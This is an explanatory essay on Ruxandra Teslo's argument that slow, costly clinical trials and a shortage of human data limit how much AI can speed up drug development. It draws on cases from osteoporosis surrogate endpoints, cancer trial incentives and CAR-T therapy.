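# Ruxandra Teslo's argument that clinical trials limit what AI can do for medicine

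## How new drugs are tested, and Ruxandra Teslo's work on trials

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo argues that AI may design better drugs but will not bring patients many more cures unless testing in people also becomes faster and cheaper. She also argues that AI needs data from those tests before it can design much better drugs.

New drugs are tested in clinical trials, which are experiments that try a treatment in people. Teslo, who trained in genomics and now works on medical policy, was responding to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years. They disagree partly about which stage of drug development takes the most time, so it helps to follow one drug through the whole process.

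### One drug, from molecule to approval

Work on a drug usually starts with a target, most often a protein involved in a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and biologists test the molecule on cells in a dish and then on animals. Cells and animals are often poor stand-ins for people. Jack Scannell, a former drug-industry analyst who now runs a small biotech company, uses the term predictive validity for how well results in cells or animals match later results in patients. In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he pointed out that around 90% of projects fail in people, and that nearly all of those had presumably looked good in mice and cell lines.

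Phase I is the first time anyone takes the drug. Doctors give it to a small group, raising the dose step by step, to find out how much people can tolerate. They also learn how much of the drug reaches the blood, whether it binds its target in human tissue and whether the immune system reacts to it. In cancer, a well-designed Phase I trial can even give early signs that the drug works. The Institute for Progress, in *Why Biotech Companies Go to Australia to Test New Drugs* (2026), puts the cost of a Phase I trial in the United States at $1.4 million to $6.6 million, depending on the type of drug. (The institute is a Washington think tank that campaigns for faster trials.)

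Phase II tests the drug in a larger group, usually up to a few hundred patients with the disease. Researchers continue to check its safety, but they also look for evidence that it works. Many drugs turn out not to work, and according to a guest column in Clinical Leader (2026), this typically becomes clear only after Phase II or Phase III, when companies have already committed most of their money.

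Phase III is the large trial on which approval normally depends. It usually compares the drug with a placebo or the existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. In a January 2026 interview with Patrick McKenzie, *We should stop burning pharma trials' lab notes*, Teslo estimated that a Phase III trial costs roughly $100 million to $500 million and takes roughly three to seven years, or more. She estimated that clinical development as a whole takes seven to ten years, and longer for some drugs.

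Every trial needs an endpoint, the outcome researchers use to judge the drug. A clinical endpoint, such as a fracture, a stroke or death, reflects how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint is a biological measure that predicts a clinical endpoint and is used in its place, as bone density is for fractures. Bone density changes sooner than fractures accumulate, so a trial allowed to use it can finish earlier. But someone must first show that changing the surrogate measure helps patients, and convince the regulator.

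If Phase III goes well, the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether the drug can be sold in the United States. The FDA has traditionally looked for two convincing trials. In 2026 it revised its draft guidance to clarify when one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence may be enough.

Teslo estimates that about 10% of drugs entering trials win approval. Estimates vary with the drugs and years counted. Wong, Siah and Lo (2019), cited in the research notes *Sources & Evidence*, analyzed more than 21,000 compounds and arrived at 13.8%. For drugs that reach Phase III, Teslo uses an average success rate of 57.8%. Together with the 10% figure, this implies that only about one in six drugs entering trials reaches Phase III, and that a large minority of those fail there, at the most expensive stage.

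The failures are also why the usual cost figures are so high. The Institute for Progress gives a range of one to more than six billion dollars for each successful drug. Teslo agreed with McKenzie that a billion is the right order of magnitude, and explained that the sum covers the drugs that failed as well as the one that succeeded. She attributed about 70% of development costs to the clinical stage. A report she co-wrote in 2024 put the share nearer 60%, with a warning that the calculation methods are disputed.

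### Who must permit a trial in the United States

Before Phase I can begin, the company needs permission from two bodies. One is the FDA, to which it sends an Investigational New Drug application (IND). The IND runs from a few hundred to a few thousand pages and covers the animal and laboratory results, how the company makes the drug, the trial plan and administrative matters. If the FDA does not object within 30 days by imposing a "clinical hold", the application takes effect.

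The other is an ethics board, known in the United States as an Institutional Review Board, which must approve the trial before anyone enrols. These boards typically wait for the FDA to finish its review before starting their own. Each hospital taking part also negotiates its own contract with the company, covering payment, liability and many other terms.

Teslo objects that review by both the regulator and an ethics board is redundant. But the thirty days are a small part of the wait. The Institute for Progress estimates that all the steps before a first human dose take roughly 18 to 24 months, and that most of the avoidable delay comes before the company files anything. FDA guidance permits simpler manufacturing standards for a small early trial, but it is so vague that companies, to be safe, follow standards close to commercial ones. Developing and validating one new laboratory test for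 a biological drug can take six months to a year. The institute drew these timelines largely from interviews with executives and investors, because most dealings between companies and the FDA are not public. Interviewees who chose to run trials abroad may be biased.

The government's own account is similar, though. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the US health department (HHS), which oversees the FDA, acknowledges that the FDA has not clearly communicated what it requires for first trials in people. On average, 380 days pass between a company's request for a preliminary meeting and its application. Ethics review, contracts and other requirements can then take as long as another 13 months before the first patient enrols. The institute estimates about six months for ethics review and contracts.

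An FDA pilot scheme may soon change some of this. Outside research institutions help companies prepare their applications, and the agency reviews each part as it arrives. The scheme is partly modelled on Australia's system, where companies need only notify the regulator of most early trials. Companies had until 30 October 2026 to apply to join, and they will submit the first applications under the scheme in 2027, according to BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026). Nobody yet knows how much time it will save.

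### Eroom's law

Teslo came to trials through a puzzle about why new drugs became more expensive to develop while reading DNA and working out the structure of proteins became enormously cheaper. In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, a fall of about a hundredfold over six decades. They named the pattern Eroom's law, reversing the name of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every couple of years. Siebe (2026), in *Why clinical trials are broken & how to fix them*, gives a similar figure, a rise of about eightyfold in the cost per drug since the 1950s.

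The decline has since stopped. Scannell told Lubroth that drugs per billion dollars fell until about 2010 and have "bumped around flat" since then. Teslo acknowledged the plateau when she spoke to McKenzie, but her *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes the trend as holding since the 1950s.

Scannell and his co-authors proposed four causes in 2012, and he still thinks them broadly right for the period up to 2010:

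- New drugs have to beat an ever better back catalogue of cheap old ones. He calls this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators have grown more cautious since 1962, when Congress tightened the law after the thalidomide disaster. Scannell would now rename this cause, because he thinks regulators mostly reflect what society expects of them.
- Companies got used to answering problems with more money and more staff.
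- Researchers overestimated how far molecular biology and the mass screening of chemicals would raise a drug's chances in people.

In support of the last point, the 2012 paper claimed that success rates in trials had stayed roughly constant for fifty years. Siebe, who is sympathetic, checked the cited source and found that it compared only two six-year periods, 1993 to 1998 and 1999 to 2004.

The trend known as Eroom's law does not by itself show that trials are to blame. Among the causes Scannell gives, strong existing drugs and cautious regulators do make trials bigger and more demanding, since it takes more patients to show a small improvement over a good treatment than a large one over none. But too much faith in screening is a problem in the laboratory. Someone could accept Scannell's whole diagnosis and still think the remedy is to test better drugs in the same kind of trials. Since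 2024, Teslo has argued at length for changing the trials as well.

### Teslo's writings, 2024 to 2026

Teslo studied biochemistry at Oxford and earned a Cambridge doctorate in genomics at the Sanger Institute. She told McKenzie that in those years she never heard of Eroom's law and heard little about how laboratory science feeds into trials. When she looked for research on how to run trials better, she found scattered papers and no institute devoted to the subject. She is interested in how much trials cost and how long they take. People often ask whether she is trying to raise success rates, and she answers that every biotech company already exists to do that.

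Teslo's first large contribution was *The case for clinical trial abundance* (2024), written with Willy Chertman while she was still a student and publishing as Ruxandra Tesloianu. It introduced a set of policy proposals presented at a workshop in Washington on 7 October 2024. Chertman is a physician and was then a fellow at the Institute for Progress, which ran the project with support from Renaissance Philanthropy, where Teslo is now a fellow. She describes herself as a co-founder of Clinical Trial Abundance. The name now also refers to a group that *Policy and Practice*, a newsletter essay by a colleague at the institute, calls an informal coalition.

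Chertman and Tesloianu opened with dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug approved in 2014. It later proved useful against heart failure and kidney disease in people without diabetes, but regulators approved it for those uses only in 2020 and 2021, even though doctors already knew a good deal about its safety. Their model for improvement was RECOVERY, the British trial that showed during the COVID-19 pandemic that a cheap steroid saves lives. By their figures, RECOVERY cost about one-eightieth as much as a traditional trial. They asked what a permanent version on an American scale would look like.

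Nine short papers by various specialists added detail to the programme. Several aimed to simplify ordinary trials, with consent forms that patients can understand, less paperwork for community clinics, and data checks that concentrate on serious risks instead of verifying every entry. Others dealt with finding volunteers and paying them properly, sharing control groups between trials in rare diseases, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a treatment or vaccine. Two proposed that the FDA publish its drug rejection letters, with confidential passages removed, and give its reviewers AI tools.

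A reader commenting on the article called the use of RECOVERY a sleight of hand, because steroids are old drugs with familiar side effects and a new compound needs much closer monitoring. That is a fair objection to treating one-eightieth as the price for trials in general. Chertman and Tesloianu had partly allowed for it. They wrote that some trials, including those of new biological drugs, are unavoidably expensive, and their case for folding trials into routine care was about treatments that doctors already commonly give.

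They also argued, in a single paragraph, that if AI speeds up the work before trials, trials will become an even tighter bottleneck and discoveries will pile up waiting for tests. They cited Amodei as someone who had seen the problem, since he had written that bureaucracy and regulation add unnecessary delay to trials.

In 2025 Teslo and Scannell published an essay, *To Get More Effective Drugs, We Need More Human Trials*. According to Siebe, it rejects two shortcuts, loosening the rules for approval and trusting AI to solve everything, because somebody still has to find out in people whether a medicine works. Critics replied that cheaper trials would turn biotechnology into a casino, with companies betting on more bad drugs at patients' risk instead of designing better ones. In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo answered that the casino comparison treats a drug's odds as fixed, whereas researchers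 who study a failed trial closely can use what they learn to improve the next version.

*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* applied the same concerns directly to AI. Asimov Press published it early in 2026, and Marginal Revolution (2026), an economics blog, ran extracts in February. Teslo started from a short exchange between Amodei and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about whether better drugs would make trials faster.

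## Teslo's first argument: better drugs do not by themselves speed up trials

Teslo disputes a view she attributes to Amodei, that trials will take about a year once AI designs better drugs. She thinks this view confuses the success rate, which is the probability that a drug entering trials proves safe and effective, with the time a trial takes once it has started. Most AI work in biology is meant to raise the success rate. The time depends on how fast a company can recruit a thousand patients at ten hospitals, ship temperature-sensitive vials across several states and work out what the regulator wants, and on how long the outcomes of the disease take to appear. She argues that confidence in the drug changes little of this, just as a better floor plan does not get a house through London's planning system.

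### Success rate and calendar time

As an invented example, suppose 10% of drugs entering trials succeed, so companies test ten candidates, on average, for each approval. If AI raised the rate to 50%, they would need to test only two, which would save a great deal of money and spare many patients from taking useless drugs. But if a full set of trials takes eight years, the drug that succeeds still spends eight years in them. If discovery takes another four years and AI made it instant, the whole process would still take eight years, down from twelve.

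Teslo's distinction is clear for a single drug but less clear for a disease, because companies often try again after a failure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies test one candidate at a time for some disease, and that each failure takes four years to show. At a 10% success rate, patients would wait through nine failures on average, or 36 years, before trials of the drug that works began. At 50%, they would wait through one failure on average, or four years. In practice companies test several candidates side by side, which narrows the gap. But a higher success rate would still bring forward the first good drug for many diseases, and Teslo's distinction understates this effect.

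AI may also shorten trials directly. Teslo accepts that it helps at the margins, by drafting regulatory documents, choosing hospitals and matching patients to trials. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development is more hopeful about cancer trials. Its analysis suggests that AI tools could take months off recruiting patients, monitoring them and interpreting the results, according to Axios' *AI brings savings to clinical trials* (2026). Those months would be a large share of a two-year trial, but a small share of one that has to follow patients for five years.

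Teslo argues that even if a drug were almost certain to work, researchers would still have to show a benefit on some endpoint. In chronic diseases, the outcomes that matter, such as disability, organ failure and death, take years to appear. Ageing is the extreme case, since researchers would have to follow large numbers of people for decades. This is her answer to the objection that near-certainty would make the trial a formality, however long it takes. She also doubts that AI can reach such certainty without much more data from people, which is her second argument. In a footnote she allows that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she does not think this solves the general problem.

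She adds that trial length affects which diseases companies work on. If AI produced good drug candidates for every disease but trials stayed slow, investors would favour diseases whose trials give quick results, such as cancer, and neglect ageing. Her main evidence is a disease that already has good drug candidates but slow trials.

### Osteoporosis

Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, an Institute for Progress case study that Teslo describes as hers, reports that more than 10 million Americans have the disease and that about a quarter of people who break a hip die within a year. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for osteoporosis. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and their response to a drug is a good guide to how women will respond. Teslo credits this model for the 83.7%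 success rate of osteoporosis drugs in Phase III, compared with an average of 57.8% across all diseases. Despite the high success rate and the large number of patients, only two candidates are left in late-stage development, by Teslo's count.

She blames the trials, where the usual endpoint is a reduction in fractures, which are rare and unpredictable even in women at high risk. Suppose that 1% of women on an existing drug break a hip each year, and that a new drug would cut this by a third. In a three-year trial of 1,000 women, half on each drug, about 15 women in one group and 10 in the other would break a hip, a difference that could easily arise by chance. With 10,000 women, the numbers would be about 150 and 100, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Real Phase III trials in osteoporosis typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million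 to $1 billion.

The better odds of success in osteoporosis do not make up for the bigger trials. Dividing the cost of a trial by the success rate gives a rough cost per Phase III success, which is $600 million to $1.2 billion for osteoporosis and about $170 million to $870 million for drugs in general. The general figure uses the rough range of $100 million to $500 million per trial that Teslo gave in her interview with McKenzie, not in the essay.

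The data company GlobalData, quoted by Pharmaceutical Technology, gives a success rate of 83% for Phase III drugs in postmenopausal osteoporosis, close to Teslo's 83.7%, but this is the share that go on to an application for approval. Regulators approve only 62.5% of those applications, according to GlobalData figures in another Pharmaceutical Technology article. Together the two rates imply that about half of the drugs entering Phase III reach the market. If Teslo's figure also measures progress to an application, osteoporosis drugs are less likely to reach the market than it suggests. The term "late-stage" is also generous. The Institute for Progress names the most advanced candidates as EB613, from the Israeli company Entera Bio, and AGA2118, from Angitia. AGA2118 was in Phase II, and Entera was still preparing its Phase III trial in August 2026, according to Entera Bio's *News Archive*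 (2026).

Cheap generic drugs are an alternative explanation for the lack of investment. Alendronate, one of a class of drugs that slow bone breakdown, won approval in the 1990s. *Regenerating Interest In Novel Drugs For Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, an undated article in the trade publication Pink Sheet, called osteoporosis a "forbidding market" because of the range of generics. Demand is also weak. Fewer than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive any drug for osteoporosis, according to the Institute for Progress, and doctors prescribe the most effective drugs less often than older, weaker ones.

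Yet when Pink Sheet called the market forbidding, Merck and a partnership of Amgen and UCB were running large Phase III programmes for two of its leading candidates. Merck's drug, odanacatib, took twelve years and about $1.6 billion in today's money. It met its effectiveness targets in more than 16,000 women, but Merck abandoned it after a later analysis showed an increased risk of stroke. Amgen and UCB won approval for romosozumab in 2019, after trials in more than 11,000 people, but its price, the injections and a warning about heart risks mean that few patients take it. So Teslo is too quick to say that biology was not why investment slowed.

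The problems of generics and trial costs also overlap. Mary Bouxsein, an orthopaedics researcher at Harvard, pointed out in 2008 that partly effective bone drugs were making trials of new ones larger, an example of Scannell's "better than the Beatles" problem.

Entera offers a small test of the two explanations, because its trial became cheaper while the generics stayed on the market. Its chief executive, Miranda Toledano, told the institute that a fracture trial would be prohibitively expensive for a company of its size. The FDA has since let the company measure bone density instead. In June Entera Bio (2026) announced that the agency had responded favourably to its plan for a 12-month trial in about 750 women. Globes' *Entera Bio raises $275m for Phase III osteoporosis drug trial* (2026) reports that the company raised the money a month later. Investors were evidently willing to enter a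 market full of generics once the trial was small enough. But Entera's drug, EB613, is a tablet form of teriparatide, a hormone drug that patients have injected since 2002. It therefore carries less risk than a new molecule and has an obvious appeal to people who dislike needles, so Entera's fundraising does not show that investors would back a new kind of bone drug.

Teslo sees less promise in using AI to make enrolling and monitoring patients cheaper. A reader on the Asimov Press site asked whether AI could cut these costs so far that a long trial no longer put investors off. Someone, apparently Teslo, agreed in reply that AI might find suitable patients in health records, but said that the lack of devices for monitoring patients at home, particularly their blood and other fluids, was a bigger obstacle than software.

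### The 2015 study of cancer research

For evidence beyond one disease, Teslo cites *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), in which Budish, Roin and Williams asked whether companies avoid drugs that take a long time to test. Companies might do so for two reasons. They usually file for a patent when they discover a drug, and a patent lasts a fixed term, such as 20 years, so each year of trials leaves one less year of exclusive sales. Managers may also care too much about quick returns. The researchers could not tell which reason matters more.

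The three researchers divided cancer patients in an American registry covering 1973 to 2011 into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, then counted the trials open to each group. They used each group's five-year survival rate as a stand-in for the length of trials, because most cancer drugs must be shown to help patients live longer, which takes longer when patients already survive for many years. For example, of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, the one in patients with advanced disease took three years and the one in patients with early disease took 18.

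They found 8.7% fewer trials where the five-year survival rate was ten percentage points higher. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while more than 17,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had come back. One possible explanation was that scientists might have fewer promising ideas for early cancers. To check, the researchers looked at leukaemias and other blood cancers, for which the FDA has long accepted remission, measured in the blood and bone marrow, as a surrogate endpoint. In a sample of 39 drug approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate endpoint, compared with 53% of those for other cancers, mostly solid tumours.

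At the same survival rate, blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers. Adjusting for market size reduces the difference to about 78% or 59%, depending on whether market size is measured by patients or years of life lost. These figures compare numbers of trials, public as well as private, and about three-quarters of the trials with a known sponsor had public funding. Teslo and the Institute for Progress, in *Proxy Praxis* (2025), both incorrectly describe the 112% as extra private investment in research. The number of trials is also a poor measure of spending, because the same budget pays for more short trials than long ones.

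The study contains better support for Teslo's point. Budish and colleagues found more trials for blood cancers than for other cancers only where patients live longer, which is where a surrogate saves the most time. Among cancers that kill quickly, where a survival trial is short anyway, the numbers were about equal. If blood cancers were simply easier to study, they should have attracted more trials in both groups. Public funders and private companies both ran fewer trials where survival was long, but the drop was steeper for companies. In what they describe as a rough calculation, the researchers estimated that each year taken off the time to market would raise research investment by 7% to 23%, a range Teslo repeats.

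The study makes it likely that long trials discourage research on some cancers. It covers only cancer, and it does not show how much of the shortage in osteoporosis comes from the length of trials and how much from their cost.

### Bone density as a surrogate endpoint

Teslo's remedy for slow outcomes is to validate more surrogate endpoints. Heart disease shows how much this can achieve. Budish and colleagues point out that almost all the familiar heart drugs, including statins, reached the market because they lowered blood pressure or cholesterol, rather than because of trials that counted heart attacks or deaths. A decades-long public study in Framingham, Massachusetts, had identified both measures as risk factors, and later trials helped to validate them as surrogates. Teslo thinks AI can help find new surrogates, but that institutions will decide how quickly anyone can use them, and she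 gives bone density as an example.

Doctors have measured bone density routinely since the 1980s, and almost every osteoporosis trial records it. In 2013 Bouxsein and other academics founded a project called SABRE to find out whether changes in density reliably predict fractures. They needed only the results of past trials, but these were scattered among companies that had merged, sold drugs to one another or signed incompatible legal agreements. The team gathered data from about 15 companies, 52 randomized trials and 160,000 patients, according to Dennis Black, a project leader quoted by his university, UCSF. The project's whole budget, some of which came from the National Dairy Council, was about $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of a typical fracture trial. Companies had little reason to pay more, since any competitor could use the result.

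By 2018 the team had found that, for spine fractures and for all other fractures combined, changes in at least one measure of bone density accounted for more than 65% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs worked. Researchers often treat that level as strong evidence for a surrogate. Blood pressure, which regulators accept as a surrogate for stroke, reaches only 58%. The link was weaker for hip fractures, which are rarer.

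The team then needed the FDA's agreement. A 2016 law had created a procedure for the agency to "qualify" a surrogate, after which any company may use it without negotiating again. SABRE applied in 2018, and the FDA accepted its full plan in 2022. In March 2024 the agency promised a ruling within ten months, according to the ASBMR (2024), the American bone research society that supported the project. The ruling came on 19 December 2025, 12 years after the project began. No other surrogate had completed the procedure.

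The FDA (2025) now accepts the change in total hip bone density after 24 months as a substitute for fractures in Phase III trials of postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of a fracture. The Institute for Progress had estimated that trials using bone density would need 500 to 1,000 patients, less than 18 months and under $100 million. Trials that use the 24-month measure will take longer than that estimate. Entera Bio's 12-month trial therefore relies on a separate agreement with the FDA, the kind the new procedure was supposed to make unnecessary. In March the company said it expected first results in the second half of 2028, about a year sooner than under its earlier plan, and promised to follow patients for another 12 months while the FDA reviews the drug.

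The history supports Teslo's claim that institutions can be slower than science. Obtaining existing data and going through FDA review took most of the twelve years. Better software might have sped up the analysis, but it could not have made the companies share their data or the FDA reach a decision.

### How a surrogate can mislead

Regulators had reason to be cautious about relying on bone density. In the 1980s, sodium fluoride raised it more than any other drug, and eight European regulators approved fluoride as a treatment. In a later four-year trial, fluoride increased density in the spine, but patients taking it had about three times as many fractures outside the spine as those on a placebo, according to *Rethinking the Appraisal and Approval of Drugs for Fracture Prevention*. Fluoride changes the mineral in bone, making the bone denser but more brittle. From the mid-1990s, companies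 had to show that a drug reduced fractures to win approval.

The Institute for Progress considers fluoride an exception. Nearly all other osteoporosis drugs either slow the breakdown of bone or stimulate new growth, and the institute argues that today's animal tests would stop a drug like fluoride before it reached people. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, FDA guidance calls for studies of bone quality in rats without ovaries and in a larger animal, because doctors have no validated way to assess bone quality in people without surgery. The institute's argument is good for drugs that work like the ones SABRE studied. It is weaker for a drug with a new mechanism, which many people hope AI will produce, because the evidence linking density to fractures comes from the older drugs.

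Smaller trials also reveal less about safety. Merck detected the strokes caused by odanacatib in a trial of more than 16,000 women. A year-long trial of 750 would record so few strokes that a moderate increase could easily go unnoticed. A company could look for such harms after approval, but by then many more people would be taking the drug.

Many surrogates already in use have much less evidence behind them than bone density. A 2024 review cited by the Institute for Progress examined 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, it found no published analysis that pooled trials to check whether changes in the surrogate predict benefits to patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong links. In cancer, the Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that only one of 15 validation studies by the FDA found a strong link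 between a surrogate and survival. The Institute for Progress wants stricter checks on these old surrogates as well as faster approval of new ones.

When a reader of Teslo's essay raised the danger of bad surrogates, a reply on the Asimov Press site, again apparently hers, said that if investment rose a lot, she would be content for some drugs to work less well as long as patients got more drugs overall. Bone density suits that trade-off because decades of fracture trials had already produced the evidence for it. Researchers have no such record for ageing, the disease area where she thinks slow trials do the most harm. They would first have to run trials long enough to link a new measure to disability or death, and the institute expects that qualifying such a surrogate could take decades without reform.

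## Teslo's second argument: AI needs more data from people

Teslo argues that drug companies have plenty of candidate drugs but no reliable way to tell which will work in people. Designing molecules faster does not help them choose. In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, she points out that developers train most AI systems for drug discovery on experiments with cells and animals, so the systems are likely to be wrong about people in the same ways those experiments are. Health records cover real patients, but people who take a drug usually differ from people who do not, so it is hard to tell what effect the drug had.

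The data Teslo wants would come from small early studies. She calls these learning trials because their main purpose is to find out how a drug and a disease behave in the human body. She calls the large Phase III studies validation trials. She argues that better AI needs better trial data, which researchers can collect only as fast as they can run the trials.

If AI produced more drug candidates without helping researchers choose better ones, weak drugs would compete with good ones for the same patients and hospitals. Something similar has already happened in cancer research. A news report by Gina Kolata, which Gelman (2018) discussed on his blog, described more than 1,000 immunotherapy trials under way and too few patients to fill them. Scannell told Lubroth that high prices for cancer drugs have attracted so much money that many candidates are now aimed at the same few targets, which has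 arguably raised the failure rate.

An anecdote in The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* supports Teslo's claim that there are plenty of drug candidates, but not her claim that it is hard to choose among them. Ben Liu, who runs a company that uses AI to develop drugs, once offered a promising academic drug to a large drug company. The company replied that it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. It evidently thought it could recognize a good drug but lacked money for trials.

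### Predictive validity

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) treated drug discovery as a search for a few good compounds among many bad ones. They measured predictive validity as the correlation between a compound's score in a laboratory model and its later performance in people. At a correlation of 0, the model is no better than chance, and at 1 it ranks every compound correctly. They found that when good compounds are rare, raising the correlation by 0.1 can help as much as screening ten, and sometimes a hundred, times as many compounds.

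A simplified calculation shows where the tenfold figure comes from. Suppose scores in the model and quality in people both follow a bell curve. The best of 1,000 compounds will typically score about 3.24 standard deviations above the average. If the correlation between score and quality is 0.5, that compound's expected quality in people is half that, or 1.62. Screening 10,000 compounds raises the top score only to about 3.85 and the expected quality to 1.93. Improving the correlation to 0.6 raises the expected quality slightly more, to 1.94, with only 1,000 compounds, a tenth of the screening.

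The history of antibiotics fits this. Around 1930, researchers tested a few hundred compounds on infected animals. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues write in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that this was more productive than the industry's screens of about ten million compounds against isolated bacterial targets around 2000. They also credit the drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus to a new method of copying the virus's genetic material in cultured cells.

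Neither of those models was a trial in people. An infected mouse or a dish of cells can be an excellent guide when a microbe causes the disease and researchers can put that microbe into the model. Depression and most cancers are much harder to reproduce, so Teslo's case for human data is stronger for them. Trials would also help researchers learn which models to trust. At present companies give people only the compounds that did well in their models, so they rarely discover that a good compound did badly in one.

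Scannell shares Teslo's worry about AI. He told Lubroth that computation in biology often lacks data rather than better algorithms, and that feeding AI data from poor models "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that start with realistic biology and use AI to get more out of it, such as Noetik, which analyses samples of human tissue. Surgeons remove such tissue during ordinary care, so Teslo goes too far when she writes that the data AI needs can only come from trials. But researchers cannot learn from a tissue sample how a whole patient will respond to months of treatment.

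### Choosing a target

Teslo uses a thought experiment about Jim Allison to separate designing a drug from knowing what the drug should do. Allison is the immunologist whose research led to ipilimumab, a cancer drug that releases a brake on the immune system. Teslo estimates that having modern antibody-design tools in the 1980s would have saved him about a year. He would still have had to discover that blocking a protein called CTLA-4 helps the immune system attack tumours, which he showed in mice in 1996. Ipilimumab was approved in 2011, after a decade of trials. The estimate is a guess about a single drug whose antibody was fairly easy to make. Better design tools would save more time on targets that chemists have failed to hit for decades.

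Human genetics does help companies choose which proteins to target. Some people inherit a variant that makes a particular protein less active. If they also get a disease less often, a drug that blocks the protein is more likely to work. Teslo cites a success rate two to three times higher for drugs with this kind of support. In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024), Minikel, Painter and colleagues matched genetic findings to more than 29,000 combinations of target and disease that companies had worked on since 2000, and found a success rate 2.6 times higher. The advantage was largest in Phases II and III, which test whether a drug works. For evidence from rare inherited diseases, where the gene responsible is usually clear, the figure was 3.7 times.

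About 10% of all drugs succeed, so if genetically supported drugs are 2.6 times as likely to succeed, roughly one in four would reach the market. That may be optimistic for a company starting today, because most of the genetic evidence was discovered after work on the drug had begun. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence also predicted later successes for diseases caused by a single gene. Common diseases are harder, and according to Minikel and colleagues, only two of 645 genes linked to type 2 diabetes since 2020 are targets of approved drugs.

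The genetic evidence supports Teslo's view that data from people are worth more than data from mice. It gives less support to her view that the data must come from trials, since geneticists collected their data from blood samples and medical records. Genetic data also cannot show whether a company's particular molecule is safe, or whether blocking a protein at the age of 70 will undo damage that began at 40.

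### What models can predict about people

Researchers have largely solved one problem of this kind before. The Institute for Progress cites a study of more than 300 compounds that British companies first gave to people between 1964 and 1985. The most common reason for dropping a compound, in 39% of cases, was that the body absorbed it or broke it down differently than earlier tests had suggested. By 2000, better laboratory tests had cut this to about 10% of failures. Drugs now fail mainly because they do not work or are not safe, which is much harder to predict in a laboratory.

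Computer models are making progress on parts of the problem. In 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance on using simulations of a drug's effects to choose the first dose for people, a choice that has traditionally relied on animal tests. In September it issued a rule that recognizes non-animal methods, including AI models and chips lined with human cells, as possible evidence of safety, but its standards of proof stay the same. Scannell thought a company called Axiom was doing promising work on predicting toxicity, but said he was judging from outside.

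*From Research to Care* (Parker, Canter and colleagues, 2026), a policy paper from Duke University, reports that companies, regulators and doctors do not yet consider these methods well enough validated to replace animal tests. A model can be accurate before anyone trusts it, but predicting a safe first dose is much easier than predicting whether a drug will help patients after two years. Teslo says trials cannot become a formality without more human data, and they would become one only if models could make the second prediction with near-certainty.

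### How CAR-T came to work

In *Clinic-in-the-Loop*, Teslo describes how small trials rescued CAR-T, a treatment for blood cancers. Doctors take T cells, immune cells that can kill other cells, from a patient's blood. They add a gene for an artificial receptor that recognizes a protein on the cancer cells, then return the T cells to the patient.

In the first generation, which reached patients in the mid-2000s, the receptor gave the T cell a single signal to kill. These cells destroyed tumour cells very effectively in the laboratory, but the benefit in patients did not last, and nobody knew why. The cells might have failed to find the cancer, the signal might have been too weak, or the cause might have been something that happens only inside the body.

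Researchers found the answer in studies that usually had fewer than ten patients. They tracked the modified cells with a test that counts copies of a chosen piece of DNA in the blood. The cells were easy to detect just after the infusion, but their numbers soon fell. Other measurements showed that the cells recognized and killed cancer cells, then became less active. So the targeting worked, but the cells did not last. Immunologists had known for decades that T cells need a second signal to stay active, and the first-generation receptor did not provide one.

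Carl June's group at the University of Pennsylvania added a second signal from a protein called 4-1BB. In a study published in 2011, they gave a leukaemia patient a very small dose of the cells. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and survived for months, and the researchers wrote that they had not expected such a low dose to work. Two years later, they reported remissions in two children with a faster-growing leukaemia.

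Novartis then sponsored ELIANA, a Phase II trial in children and young adults whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. By Teslo's figures, 82% of the patients who received the cells went into complete remission, and about 55% to 60% were alive after five years, compared with 10% to 20% of patients given earlier treatments. ELIANA had no control group, but patient selection alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large. The FDA approved the treatment, Kymriah, in 2017.

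The CAR-T story is good evidence that laboratory tests can miss a flaw that makes a treatment fail, and that careful measurements in a few patients can find it. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Teslo picked a treatment that succeeded. Estimating that would require including the treatments that researchers studied just as closely but never managed to fix. CAR-T also suits this method unusually well because doctors can count the cells in a blood sample and leukaemia responds within weeks, whereas a drug for Alzheimer's disease may show no effect for a year or more.

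AI had no role in this work. June's group and others learned what they needed from a handful of patients because they already knew a lot of immunology. Most AI models train on far more examples than a ten-person trial can supply. CAR-T is therefore better evidence for running more learning trials than for the claim that such trials would greatly improve AI. One could even argue that a capable AI with the same textbooks would have proposed the second signal before the first patient was treated. Teslo would answer that theory alone could not establish that the signal would work, and that the result surprised even the people who designed the cells.

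### The casino objection

Teslo does not name the critics who said that easier trials would turn biotechnology into a casino. Their ethical concern is common in cancer research. A speaker in a talk published by Consilium Scientific said that many cancer drugs in trials turn out to be inactive and can still expose patients to toxic effects, so a drug should have a reasonable chance of working before it enters a trial.

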